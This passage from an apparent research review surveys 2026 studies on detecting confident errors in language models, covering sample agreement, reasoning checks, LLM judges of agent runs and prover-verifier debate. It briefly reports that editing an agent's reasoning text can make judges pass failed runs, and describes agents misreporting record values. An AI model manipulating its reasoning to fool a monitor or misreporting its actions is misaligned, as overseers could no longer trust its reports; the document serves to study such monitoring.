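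Some of the gain may simply come from running the answer through a model that encodes more knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to about 0.84, while adding one with 70 billion or more raised it to between 0.87 and 0.88. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's hidden states.

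### Wrong answers coincide more often with reasoning on

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examines how reasoning affects repeated errors by testing two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Both modes use the same weights, the learned numbers that define a model. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one cannot show the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in training and often in size. The study also includes four other models and collects eight answers per problem from each model in each mode tested, for a total of 74,944 answers to 1,171 problems.

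Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give wrong answer a. If a model answers "12" six times and "15" twice, and both are wrong, C is (30 + 2)/56, or 0.57. If all eight wrong answers are the same, C is 1.

| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters, reasoning off / on | 32 billion parameters, reasoning off / on |
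|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.379 / 0.509 | 0.297 / 0.487 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.141 / 0.263 | 0.096 / 0.193 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.218 / 0.253 | 0.163 / 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.650 / 0.771 | 0.609 / 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.601 / 0.748 | 0.590 / 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. Four of the ten differences could individually be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that all ten are in the same direction.

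Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the problems they still got wrong may have been those with one especially tempting wrong answer. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. One comparison had too few such problems, and the probability rose in the other nine.

Reasoning reduced the share of problems with mostly wrong answers from 37% to 14%, but the remaining wrong answers were more alike. Agreement also became a somewhat weaker signal. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one.

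Adding other signals didn't make up for this. Althoubi fitted a linear model on MATH-500 to combine agreement with a probe, token entropy, the answer's log-probability, trace length and a count of hedging words. Across all five benchmarks, the combination's AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone, averaged over eight model-mode pairs. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the average change was −0.0003, and the combination did worse than agreement alone for five of the eight pairs.

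Some of the signals also changed meaning between settings. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer token counted in the answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. The hedging count looked useful on MATH-500, with an AUROC of 0.807 for the same model with reasoning on, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of trace length. Longer traces contain more hedges and are more often wrong, so the count had mostly measured length. None of the six signals measures contradictions in the reasoning, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from checking for them.

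### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a wrong answer can develop. In *committed failure*, the model settles on a wrong path early in its trace. In *persistent uncertainty*, it never settles, and signs of doubt accumulate until the end.

Repeated sampling can reveal persistent uncertainty, because an uncertain model tends to give different answers across runs. It misses committed failure when the model follows the same wrong path in every run, but can detect it when the model follows a different wrong path each time, because the answers then disagree.

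Thoria and colleagues looked for the two patterns in token probabilities. For each combination of model and benchmark, they used a classifier to predict failure from the uncertainty in the first 128 tokens, in longer portions, and in the whole trace. They labelled a combination "committed" if an early portion predicted failure better than the whole trace, and "persistent" if the whole trace was best. Of 23 combinations, some of which covered only part of a benchmark, 14 were committed and 9 were persistent.

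They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases: all 14 committed combinations and six of the nine persistent ones. In the other three, the early portion and the whole trace predicted failure almost equally well. The result is weaker than it sounds because the 14 committed combinations were bound to pass. A combination counted as committed only if an early portion had already predicted failure better than the whole trace. The labels describe a model's failures on a whole benchmark, so a reviewer can't use them to tell whether a particular answer is a committed failure.

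The link to repeated sampling was tested in only three combinations, all on GPQA Diamond. With 15 samples per question, agreement predicted failure about equally well in all three, even though one (Gemma 4 31B) was committed. Adding token uncertainty to agreement helped Gemma least, although agreement should miss the most failures in a committed model. All the gains were small enough to be due to chance, so the labels have not yet helped predict where sampling will fail.

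### A pre-registered test on medical questions

For their preprint *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan before testing seven open-weight models. They sampled ten answers per question and used the entropy of the answers to predict errors. The preprint has not yet passed peer review.

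| Dataset | AUROC | Accuracy gain from answering only the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Disagreement between repeated answers was the strongest signal of error where wrong answers varied more than right ones. On LongHealth, average agreement was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. On MIMIC-IV-ED, a task in which the models decided where emergency patients should go next, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79. Disagreement was a weak signal there because the models repeated their wrong decisions almost as consistently as their right ones.

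Taking a majority vote over the same ten samples raised accuracy by only 0.15 points. Eryılmaz and colleagues recommend using disagreement to choose which answers to review, but never treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

### What a reasoning check can add when every sample agrees

Samples can agree on an answer but give different reasons for it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, look for such differences in a medical question-answering system that takes eight samples per question. On MedQA, all eight samples agreed in the first round on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong.

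One proposed check extracts the conclusion of each explanation and estimates how far the conclusions in each pair imply each other. The rationale is that a model that knows the answer will cite the same mechanism each time, while a model that repeats a learned mistake has to invent a new justification each time. This may not hold for common misconceptions, which often come with a standard justification.

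Their other check is to search for evidence against the unanimous answer, show it to the model and ask again. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. A change is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers did not change.

With both checks, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. For the 746 MedQA questions, that would mean declining about 334, avoiding about 63 of the 100 errors but also losing about 271 right answers.

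Other reasoning checks need only one sample. In the earlier cough case, a timing check would reject enalapril as the trigger even if every sample named it. A mismatch check could flag a unanimous recommendation to wait if the explanations describe an emergency.

All of these checks may miss an error if the reasoning in every sample is correct but starts from the same false premise, such as the supposed penicillin allergy in the earlier prescription example. To find the error, a reviewer would have to check the premise itself, either in a medical reference or with a second model that doesn't make the same mistake.

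## Language models as judges of reasoning

Most of the checks described so far require interpreting text, such as inferring an action from the reasoning, matching two names for the same cause, or deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. People can't do this for thousands of answers, so researchers usually use a *model judge*, a language model prompted to assess another model's output or its own. The judge's mistakes then make the check less accurate. The results so far are mixed. GPT-4o-mini detected unfaithful reasoning fairly well (an AUROC of 0.782), but CoRA's judges were often lenient towards wrong answers.

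### What the judge can see

Suppose a customer service agent has to check that an order is eligible before refunding it. If it skips the check but refunds the correct amount, its final message is the same as if it had followed the procedure. To detect the omission, a judge needs to see the agent's actions as well as the customer's request and the final message. To check a figure the agent quotes, the judge also needs the data the agent received. A tester can choose whether to show the judge the agent's reasoning too.

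*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested language models as judges on a simulated support desk. A scripted agent produced correct runs, and a program made faulty copies by changing one step in each. The judges assessed 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final message unchanged. Qwen2.5 14B saw only the request and the final message, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. It could not have detected the faults, because its input was identical to that of the correct run, and it flagged the correct versions just as often.

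### Discriminating or merely flagging more

Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from. *Paired discrimination* is the difference between the two flag rates:

Δ = P(flag | faulty version) − P(flag | correct version)

If a judge flags only the faulty version in 40 of 60 pairs and only the correct version in 4, Δ is 36/60, or 0.60. A pair counts as zero if the judge flags both versions or neither. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall and a Δ of zero. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything, 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones.

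Qwen did much better when it saw every step and was instructed to check each one. It flagged every fault of the four kinds that left the final message unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. In a follow-up experiment that separated the two changes, Δ on these faults was 0.69 when Qwen saw the steps but was instructed to judge only the final message, and about zero when it was instructed to check each step but saw only the message. Qwen therefore needed to see the steps to detect these faults, and the instruction to check each one helped further.

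Qwen rarely checked the final message against the evidence, even with every step visible. In 50 runs, the program had added one of four invented promises to the message. Qwen caught one of these promises all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. It accepted "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order" with 92% confidence, though no subscription appeared in the data. A majority vote over three samples didn't help. It missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the samples had flagged the run.

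False alarms can also change which judge looks best. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible one that did not follow. The judges saw each solution up to and including the replaced step, and decided whether that step followed.

| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Original steps flagged | Difference |
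|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 points |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 points |

DeepSeek caught the most errors but was the worst at telling altered steps from original ones. All three judges did worse when they had to find the faulty step in a whole solution, and they flagged 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions.

### Unsafe actions in health records

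*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) is the most detailed test for medicine. It applies the paired method to agents that read electronic health records and place orders. The tasks came from MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 100 de-identified patient profiles. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, 137 by two AI agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges weren't reacting to the editing itself.

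Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged every run. The table shows their average results when they had to check each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the health-record responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
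| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Giving the judge the responses from the health record raised Δ by 0.39 over all faults and by 0.64 for misreported values, where the agent gave a figure that contradicted the record. The judge could not check the figure without the record.

Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve overall discrimination, and it lowered Δ for misreported values from 0.63 to 0.45. Misreported values make up more than half of the faults that changed the final answer, which accounts for the fall in Δ for answer-changing faults from 0.68 to 0.59. Changing the instructions moved Δ by at most 0.10, less than changing the evidence did.

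Ghafouri also compared the judges with a program that applied fixed rules and could read the whole record. The table gives the share of faults caught by the rules and by a majority of the judges:

| Error | Cases | Fixed rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order conflicts with a test result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
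| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Missing order reported as placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority caught 97% of the faults. The dozen or so that both missed must all be misreported values, because for every other type of error, one of the two caught every case. The benchmark's own grader, which has the reference answers, accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check.

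The comparison favours the rules in one respect, because a run had to pass them to count as correct. They therefore could not raise a false alarm on a correct run. Individual judges flagged between 1% and 14% of correct runs when shown everything, and these false alarms carry over to the combination. Even a low false-alarm rate matters if errors are rare. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be genuine, rising to 63% if 5% were faulty.

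Medical training did not make a better judge. MedGemma 27B had a Δ of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while no other judge missed any when it saw everything.

### Why reasoning can mislead a judge

Ghafouri did not test why the reasoning hurt. The judge probably treats a coherent argument as support for the wrong figure it contains, although both come from the same agent. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the reasoning text, and not the agent's actions, can make judges pass more failed runs.

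Judges may also rate fluent reasoning as complete when steps are missing. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from correct solutions, and the judges' completeness scores still averaged about 3 out of 4.

Sometimes the judge identifies the error but lets it pass. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge wrote that the reported value contradicted the record. This is a reasoning–action mismatch in the judge itself, which a program could look for by comparing each verdict with its explanation.

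Despite these results, a judge checking for a mismatch has to read the reasoning, because the check is about the reasoning itself. Ghafouri's judges had to decide whether the agent had acted correctly and safely, which a judge can determine from the record.

### Asking a model to recognise its own flawed rationale

Many systems have a model review its own work, which assumes that the model judges by the same standard it used when writing. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this assumption in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, using ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction.

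In one of their 12 tests, the model must answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that the explanation is wrong. The prompt's example explains that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. In a second call, the same model sees the question and its own response, and must say whether the answer is right but the reasoning incorrect or misleading. It is consistent if it says yes.

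Because a guess would be right half the time, Mancoridis and Hitzig adjust the score for chance:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

The average for this test was 0.58, so the models recognised about 79% of their own flawed rationales. GPT-4o recognised all of its own, while GPT-5 did no better than chance. When the models had to write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then recognise that the reasoning was incomplete, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than guessing.

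A low score doesn't show whether the model failed at writing the explanation or at judging it. The model may have written a sound explanation when it should have written a flawed one, and then judged it correctly. A high score is ambiguous too, because the consistent reply in all the tests of rationales is "yes", so a model that always says yes would get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a tendency to agree may affect the results.

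They then compared consistency with how often each model repeated errors that physicians had confirmed. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, more consistent models made more of these errors. The coefficient was 1.116 on a log-odds scale, so an increase of 0.1 in adjusted agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of an error.

The relationship held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (a coefficient of 0.147, p = 0.66), so a reviewer can't use it to identify which answers to distrust. The result also comes from only ten models, and it weakens substantially without the test of incomplete reasoning. It doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it gives no support for choosing a model for clinical work on the grounds that the model agrees with its own reviews.

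### Judges that share confident errors

A second model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how much models' errors overlap on tasks such as rating essays and chatbot replies. They compared three language models with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

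They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, or 84 errors per model. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected share would have been 50.3%, based on how often they gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the observed share was 86.5% and the expected share was 47.9%.

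Some of these errors are debatable. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and 62 of them were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The judges may share an interpretation of the criteria that differs from the raters' but isn't clearly wrong.

The overlap still limits a common design, in which a cheap model answers when it is confident and passes the rest to a stronger one. Such a system beats the stronger model only where the cheap one is right and the stronger one is wrong. When Jev answered first and language models from the same inexpensive tier served as backup, the system gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. The problem remained with more expensive backup models.

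Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten at 3.51 independent judges, even when they are unanimous, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not simply explain the shared errors. In Ghafouri's study, combining all six judges raised Δ only from 0.81 to about 0.85.

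It is therefore worth testing a second model on the first model's confident errors before relying on it. The overlap between the two models' errors can be much smaller, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues compared. Different evidence may also help more than a different model. Ghafouri's fixed rules caught most of the errors that the majority of judges missed, raising detection from 87% to 97%.

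### Letting a second model challenge one claim

A judge can also question the model before deciding. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, have one model, the prover, defend an answer to another, the verifier:

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately, plus a short explanation.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it because of a clear flaw, or challenges the single claim it finds most doubtful.
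3. After a challenge, the prover defends that claim. It may also change its answer.
4. The verifier decides again. If it hasn't accepted the argument after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

The answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. In the earlier prescription example, the verifier could challenge the claim that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and the prover could cite only an upset stomach as evidence.

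Sedoc and colleagues tested the procedure on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. *Coverage* is the share of answers that counted as high-confidence.

| Prover and verifier | Coverage | Accuracy, high-confidence | Accuracy, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Same, with at least one challenge required | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
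| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |

The models differ between rows, so the rows do not form a single trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Only the first two rows compare a lenient verifier with a stricter one for the same prover. Gemini's high accuracy is mostly due to a strong prover, since 90.7% of the answers outside the high-confidence group were also right.

Separating the two roles seems to help. High-confidence answers were more accurate than the rest by 14 percentage points when Sonnet performed both roles in a single call, and by about 30 points when Haiku was the verifier.

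Agreement among repeated answers beat the stricter verifier on both coverage and accuracy. Eight samples from Sonnet were unanimous on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. This method needed eight calls per question, compared with about six for the verifier.

The procedure still caught some errors that agreement missed. All samples agreed on 142 answers, of which 12 were wrong. The stricter procedure withheld high confidence from 35 of the 142, including 8 of the 12 errors. Its recall was therefore 67% and its precision 23%, compared with a precision of 8.5% for flagging at random. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73 on these answers. These figures are rough because there were only 12 errors.

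The verifier also has to know enough about the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, with Sonnet as prover and Haiku as verifier, only 15.2% of the high-confidence answers, those Haiku accepted, were right, compared with about 22% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers were again more accurate than the rest (59.0% compared with 31.0%), but 41% of them were still wrong. Sedoc and colleagues describe the lower accuracy of accepted answers in the first pairing as a warning that needs no answer key, but detecting it requires knowing which answers are right.

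### Choosing and testing a judge

A judge checking factual claims should see the source data, and Ghafouri's results support leaving out the agent's reasoning. To check for a mismatch between the reasoning and the recommendation, the judge should see the reasoning with the recommendation hidden. Running the two checks as separate calls keeps a persuasive argument from affecting the comparison with the data.

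A fixed rule is preferable to a language model judge when someone can state the requirement exactly and a program can read the relevant data, such as a requirement that a laboratory test come before an order. But rules catch only the faults they describe, and they can be too strict. Mohammadi added a rule that the support agent must follow its steps in a set order. The rule caught all 50 cases of a fault that the other rules had missed, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a real agent that those rules had passed.

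Paired cases make it possible to test a judge before using it:

1. Collect outputs that an expert or a reliable program has verified as correct. To test for confident errors, choose ones that the model gave with high confidence.
2. Copy each output and introduce one realistic error, leaving everything else unchanged. Make some copies with harmless edits too.
3. Have the judge assess every version separately, without knowing which are pairs.
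4. Calculate Δ for each kind of error, along with the share of correct outputs flagged.
5. Estimate how many flags would be genuine at the error rate expected in use.

The last step needs many correct cases. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs it flagged would actually be faulty.

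Judges need to be tested separately on naturally occurring errors, because these can be harder to spot than artificial ones. Qwen flagged 44 of 50 runs that Mohammadi's program had cut short, but only 6 of 13 in which a real agent had stopped too early. Most of the runs it missed ended with a reply that read as though the agent had resolved the case.

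## Comparing and combining the signals

The AUROCs in the previous sections cannot be used to rank the signals, because they come from different models, questions and definitions of an error. The model and the task can change a score more than the choice of signal does. For example, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 on one set of trivia answers, but 0.471 on a set of factual questions answered by a much smaller model.

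### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing signals requires scoring the same answers with each one and using the same correctness label throughout, and the choice of label can change the finding. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran question-answering agents ten times per question and called a question consistent if the runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. When a program marked answers by matching their text against the key, three of four models were less accurate on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones among the hardest questions. But about 30% of the answers it marked wrong on consistent questions were right, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". This pattern disappeared under a scoring rule based on shared words.

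Thresholds and weights have to come from separate data, since a threshold chosen on the test answers will look better than it is. The direction of a signal has to come from separate data too, because Althoubi found that the same signal could count in an answer's favour in one model and against it in another.

The methods should also be compared at equal compute. Stating a confidence takes a few extra words of output, while measuring agreement among five answers requires generating all five. If a method samples five answers and then makes twenty further calls, the fair baseline is agreement among as many answers as the same total compute could generate.

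Multiple-choice questions limit the AUROC a signal can reach, because a lucky guess counts as right but looks as doubtful as a wrong guess. Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. It gets another 20% right by luck, so half of its right answers are guesses. Even a signal that always distinguished known answers from guesses would have an AUROC of only 0.75 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). Althoubi gives the example of a signal that scores 0.605 against a ceiling of 0.735, and would look broken if the ceiling were ignored.

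Finally, the comparison should lead to a decision, such as which answers to review. For confident errors, that decision concerns only the high-confidence answers. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Solar Decide ranked its answers better overall than Kev 4B but got a much larger share of its most confident ones wrong (10.8% against 3.0%). Similarly, among Mehta's agents, counting action sequences detected failures best in Gemini 3 Pro (AUROC 0.775), but answering only when three runs agreed on the answer raised Gemini's accuracy by just 1.2 percentage points, compared with 6 to 14 points for the other three models.

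### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare reasoning–action mismatch or causal coherence with both stated confidence and certainty markers among high-confidence answers.

Two studies compare mismatch-based methods with other signals, but neither reports results separately for confident runs or answers. Pandya and colleagues found that their mismatch judge and a count of conflict words predicted failed coding runs about equally well. When they reworded the reasoning in eight runs to soften the conflict words, the judge's verdict stayed the same each time, so it was not reacting only to those words. Wang and colleagues compared RACE, which includes a term for mismatch, with methods that score only the answers.

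The evidence on reasoning checks and the evidence on confident errors therefore come from different experiments.

### Apple's on-device model

An August 2026 audit by Pandey and colleagues covers the signals that need less computation. They tested the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. It runs on the user's device, usually with no larger model or moderator to catch its mistakes. Its stated confidence in factual answers averaged 98.8 out of 100, but more than two-thirds of those answers were both confident and wrong. Because almost all its answers are confident, a comparison across all of them is close to a comparison within the high-confidence group.

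| Signal | AUROC, trivia (TriviaQA) | AUROC, school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Ratio and confidence fused | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The hedge-to-verify ratio compares how much a reasoning trace hedges with how much it checks its own work. Its small advantage on maths came from trace length, and its AUROC fell to 0.502 after Pandey and colleagues controlled for length. Length itself helped only on the maths problems, probably because harder problems lead to longer working. The same researchers had earlier found the ratio to be a better signal than length in large reasoning models, but that finding did not carry over to the different kind of model in this study.

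Agreement was the only signal that worked on both tasks. It beat the best low-compute signal by 0.19 on trivia and 0.11 on maths, but it took five times as much compute as a single answer.

Pandey and colleagues also analyzed confident answers alone, using 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, of which 858 were right. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and the stated confidence itself. A classifier using all 15 had an AUROC of 0.548, and a more flexible one reached 0.566. The most informative single feature was stated confidence, with an effect size equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.53. They also say that Apple's confident errors were harder to detect than those of any comparable model, but their figure for Gemma 3 4B (0.542) is slightly lower than Apple's.

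None of the 15 features measures whether the reasoning supports the answer. The structured output format used for most of the audit also suppresses the reasoning, so a mismatch check would have had little reasoning to compare with the answer. The result therefore rules out surface cues for this model but leaves reasoning checks untested.

The audit also turned agreement into a decision. With a threshold tuned on separate questions, the app would withhold an answer when the five samples disagreed too much. The reported percentages imply these counts for 103 factual questions:

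| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 44 | 59 |
| Shown to the user | 24 | 5 |
| Withheld | 20 | 54 |

Accuracy among the answers shown rose from 43% to 83%, but the user received an answer to only 28% of the questions. On questions with a false premise, such as those about things that do not exist, the rate of confidently invented answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. The right response to every one of those questions was to decline or correct the premise, so an app that withheld every answer would have reduced the rate to 0%.

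### Agreement and stated confidence in other settings

Mehta compared the same two signals in larger models acting as agents, running each of 100 questions five times. In the table, "agreement" refers to Mehta's measures of consistency across runs.

| Model | Agreement | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

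Agreement was the best signal each time, and adding stated confidence to it did not help. Its advantage was smallest for Claude, the most accurate of the three models. About 61% of Claude's errors came with consistent behaviour, compared with 25% of Llama's, so repeating the task exposed a smaller share of Claude's errors.

Certainty markers were a weak signal of error in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Some of the questions left out a detail needed to answer them. The models attempted 471 of these, and they mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 27 cases.

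Agreement can be just as poor a signal when the model lacks information and nothing in the question shows that it is missing. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions that give a common word a special local meaning. When the model had not seen the definition, disagreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.557 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.463. A familiar word gives the model no sign that its usual meaning is wrong. A mismatch check would probably pass these answers too, because the reasoning can follow correctly from the wrong meaning.

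Systems that search for documents before answering have a similar weakness. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) found that five samples showed no disagreement on 41% of errors with ordinary document search, 58% with a search over a graph of linked facts, and 16% in a stress test. No measure of disagreement among those samples could catch these errors. With twenty samples, 68% of the errors on one question set still showed no disagreement. Graph-based answers also come with named entities and sources, so a wrong one can look as though someone has already checked it.

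### Whether a model can rank its own solutions

Agreement uses the final answers and discards the reasoning. A study from June 2026 tries to recover some of what is lost. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, ask a model to rank its own solutions several times and measure how stable the ranking is:

1. **Sample.** The model writes five solutions to the same question.
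2. **Compare.** The same model sees two solutions at a time and picks the better one. Each trial uses four pairs, drawn at random so that they connect all five solutions.
3. **Rank.** A Bradley–Terry model gives each solution a strength θ, so that the probability of solution i beating solution j is e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, turns these probabilities into a share for each solution, with the shares adding up to one.
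4. **Repeat.** Five trials, each with new pairs, give five rankings.
5. **Measure the entropy.** The entropy of the averaged ranking splits into two parts:

Total = ambiguity within trials + instability across trials

Ambiguity is the average entropy of the separate rankings, and instability is the entropy of the averaged ranking minus the ambiguity. In an invented example with three solutions, one trial gives shares of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17, and the next gives 0.17, 0.41 and 0.42. Each ranking has an entropy of 1.031 and the averaged ranking has an entropy of 1.086, so the instability is 0.055. If both trials had given the same shares, the instability would be zero.

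Graph-based coherence scores measure how similar traces are to one another, whereas this method measures how stable the model's preferences among them are. On maths problems, instability was associated with wrong answers and ambiguity with right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, their correlations with accuracy were −0.37 and 0.42, respectively. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous ranking can mean that several good routes to the answer are competing.

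They tested five models on eight benchmarks with a score that adds instability to the entropy of the answers. A second version uses ambiguity and subtracts the answer entropy. They compared the scores by Sel-AUC, which summarises accuracy as one withholds more of the least reliable questions. The combined scores usually beat answer entropy alone on maths and on some knowledge questions. The largest gains were 0.134 for Amazon Nova Premier and 0.120 for Qwen 3 32B, both on maths contests.

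It is less clear that the method achieves its stated purpose of finding errors on which all samples agree. The study calls a question unreliable if at least one of the five solutions is wrong. Two different answers cannot both be right, so any real disagreement already proves a question unreliable. In the two cases with the largest gains, answer entropy alone separated unreliable questions from reliable ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00). In those cases, the five samples therefore never all agreed on a wrong answer, because entropy would have scored such a question the same as a reliable one. The gains must come from better ordering of questions on which the samples already disagreed.

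Unanimous errors did occur on other benchmarks, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how well the method ranked them. Let s be the share of unreliable questions with a unanimous wrong answer. If five right answers always have zero entropy, answer entropy has an AUROC of 1 − s/2. When the combined score has an AUROC of A, its AUROC for unanimous wrong answers against unanimous right ones is at least

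(A − (1 − s)) / s

For Nova on synthetic arithmetic, answer entropy scored 0.948, so s is about 0.10. Adding instability raised the score to 0.998, which implies a score of at least 0.98 on the unanimous errors. On MATH-500, the same calculation gives lower bounds of only 0.54 to 0.60 for the five models. The true values may be higher, but the only strong evidence that the method exposes silent errors comes from one model doing arithmetic.

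In a control experiment, replacing the model's verdicts with random ones lowered the average AUROC of instability on synthetic arithmetic from 0.806 to 0.568, which shows that the model's preferences matter. But DeepSeek R1 still scored 0.747, so some of its apparent signal came from another part of the procedure.

The method fails on HotpotQA, where the model has to find and combine facts. The five solutions look up the same facts in much the same way and differ mainly in style, so the model's preferences between them are close to 50–50 and they get nearly equal shares. The rankings then look alike whether the answer is right or wrong. Adding the ranking signal to answer entropy lowered Claude's Sel-AUC from 0.839 to 0.742. If the shares are nearly equal on a new task, that is a reason to use agreement alone.

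The method also used more computation than the agreement baseline, because it made 20 comparisons per question on top of the five solutions that both used.

### Three signals fused at four samples

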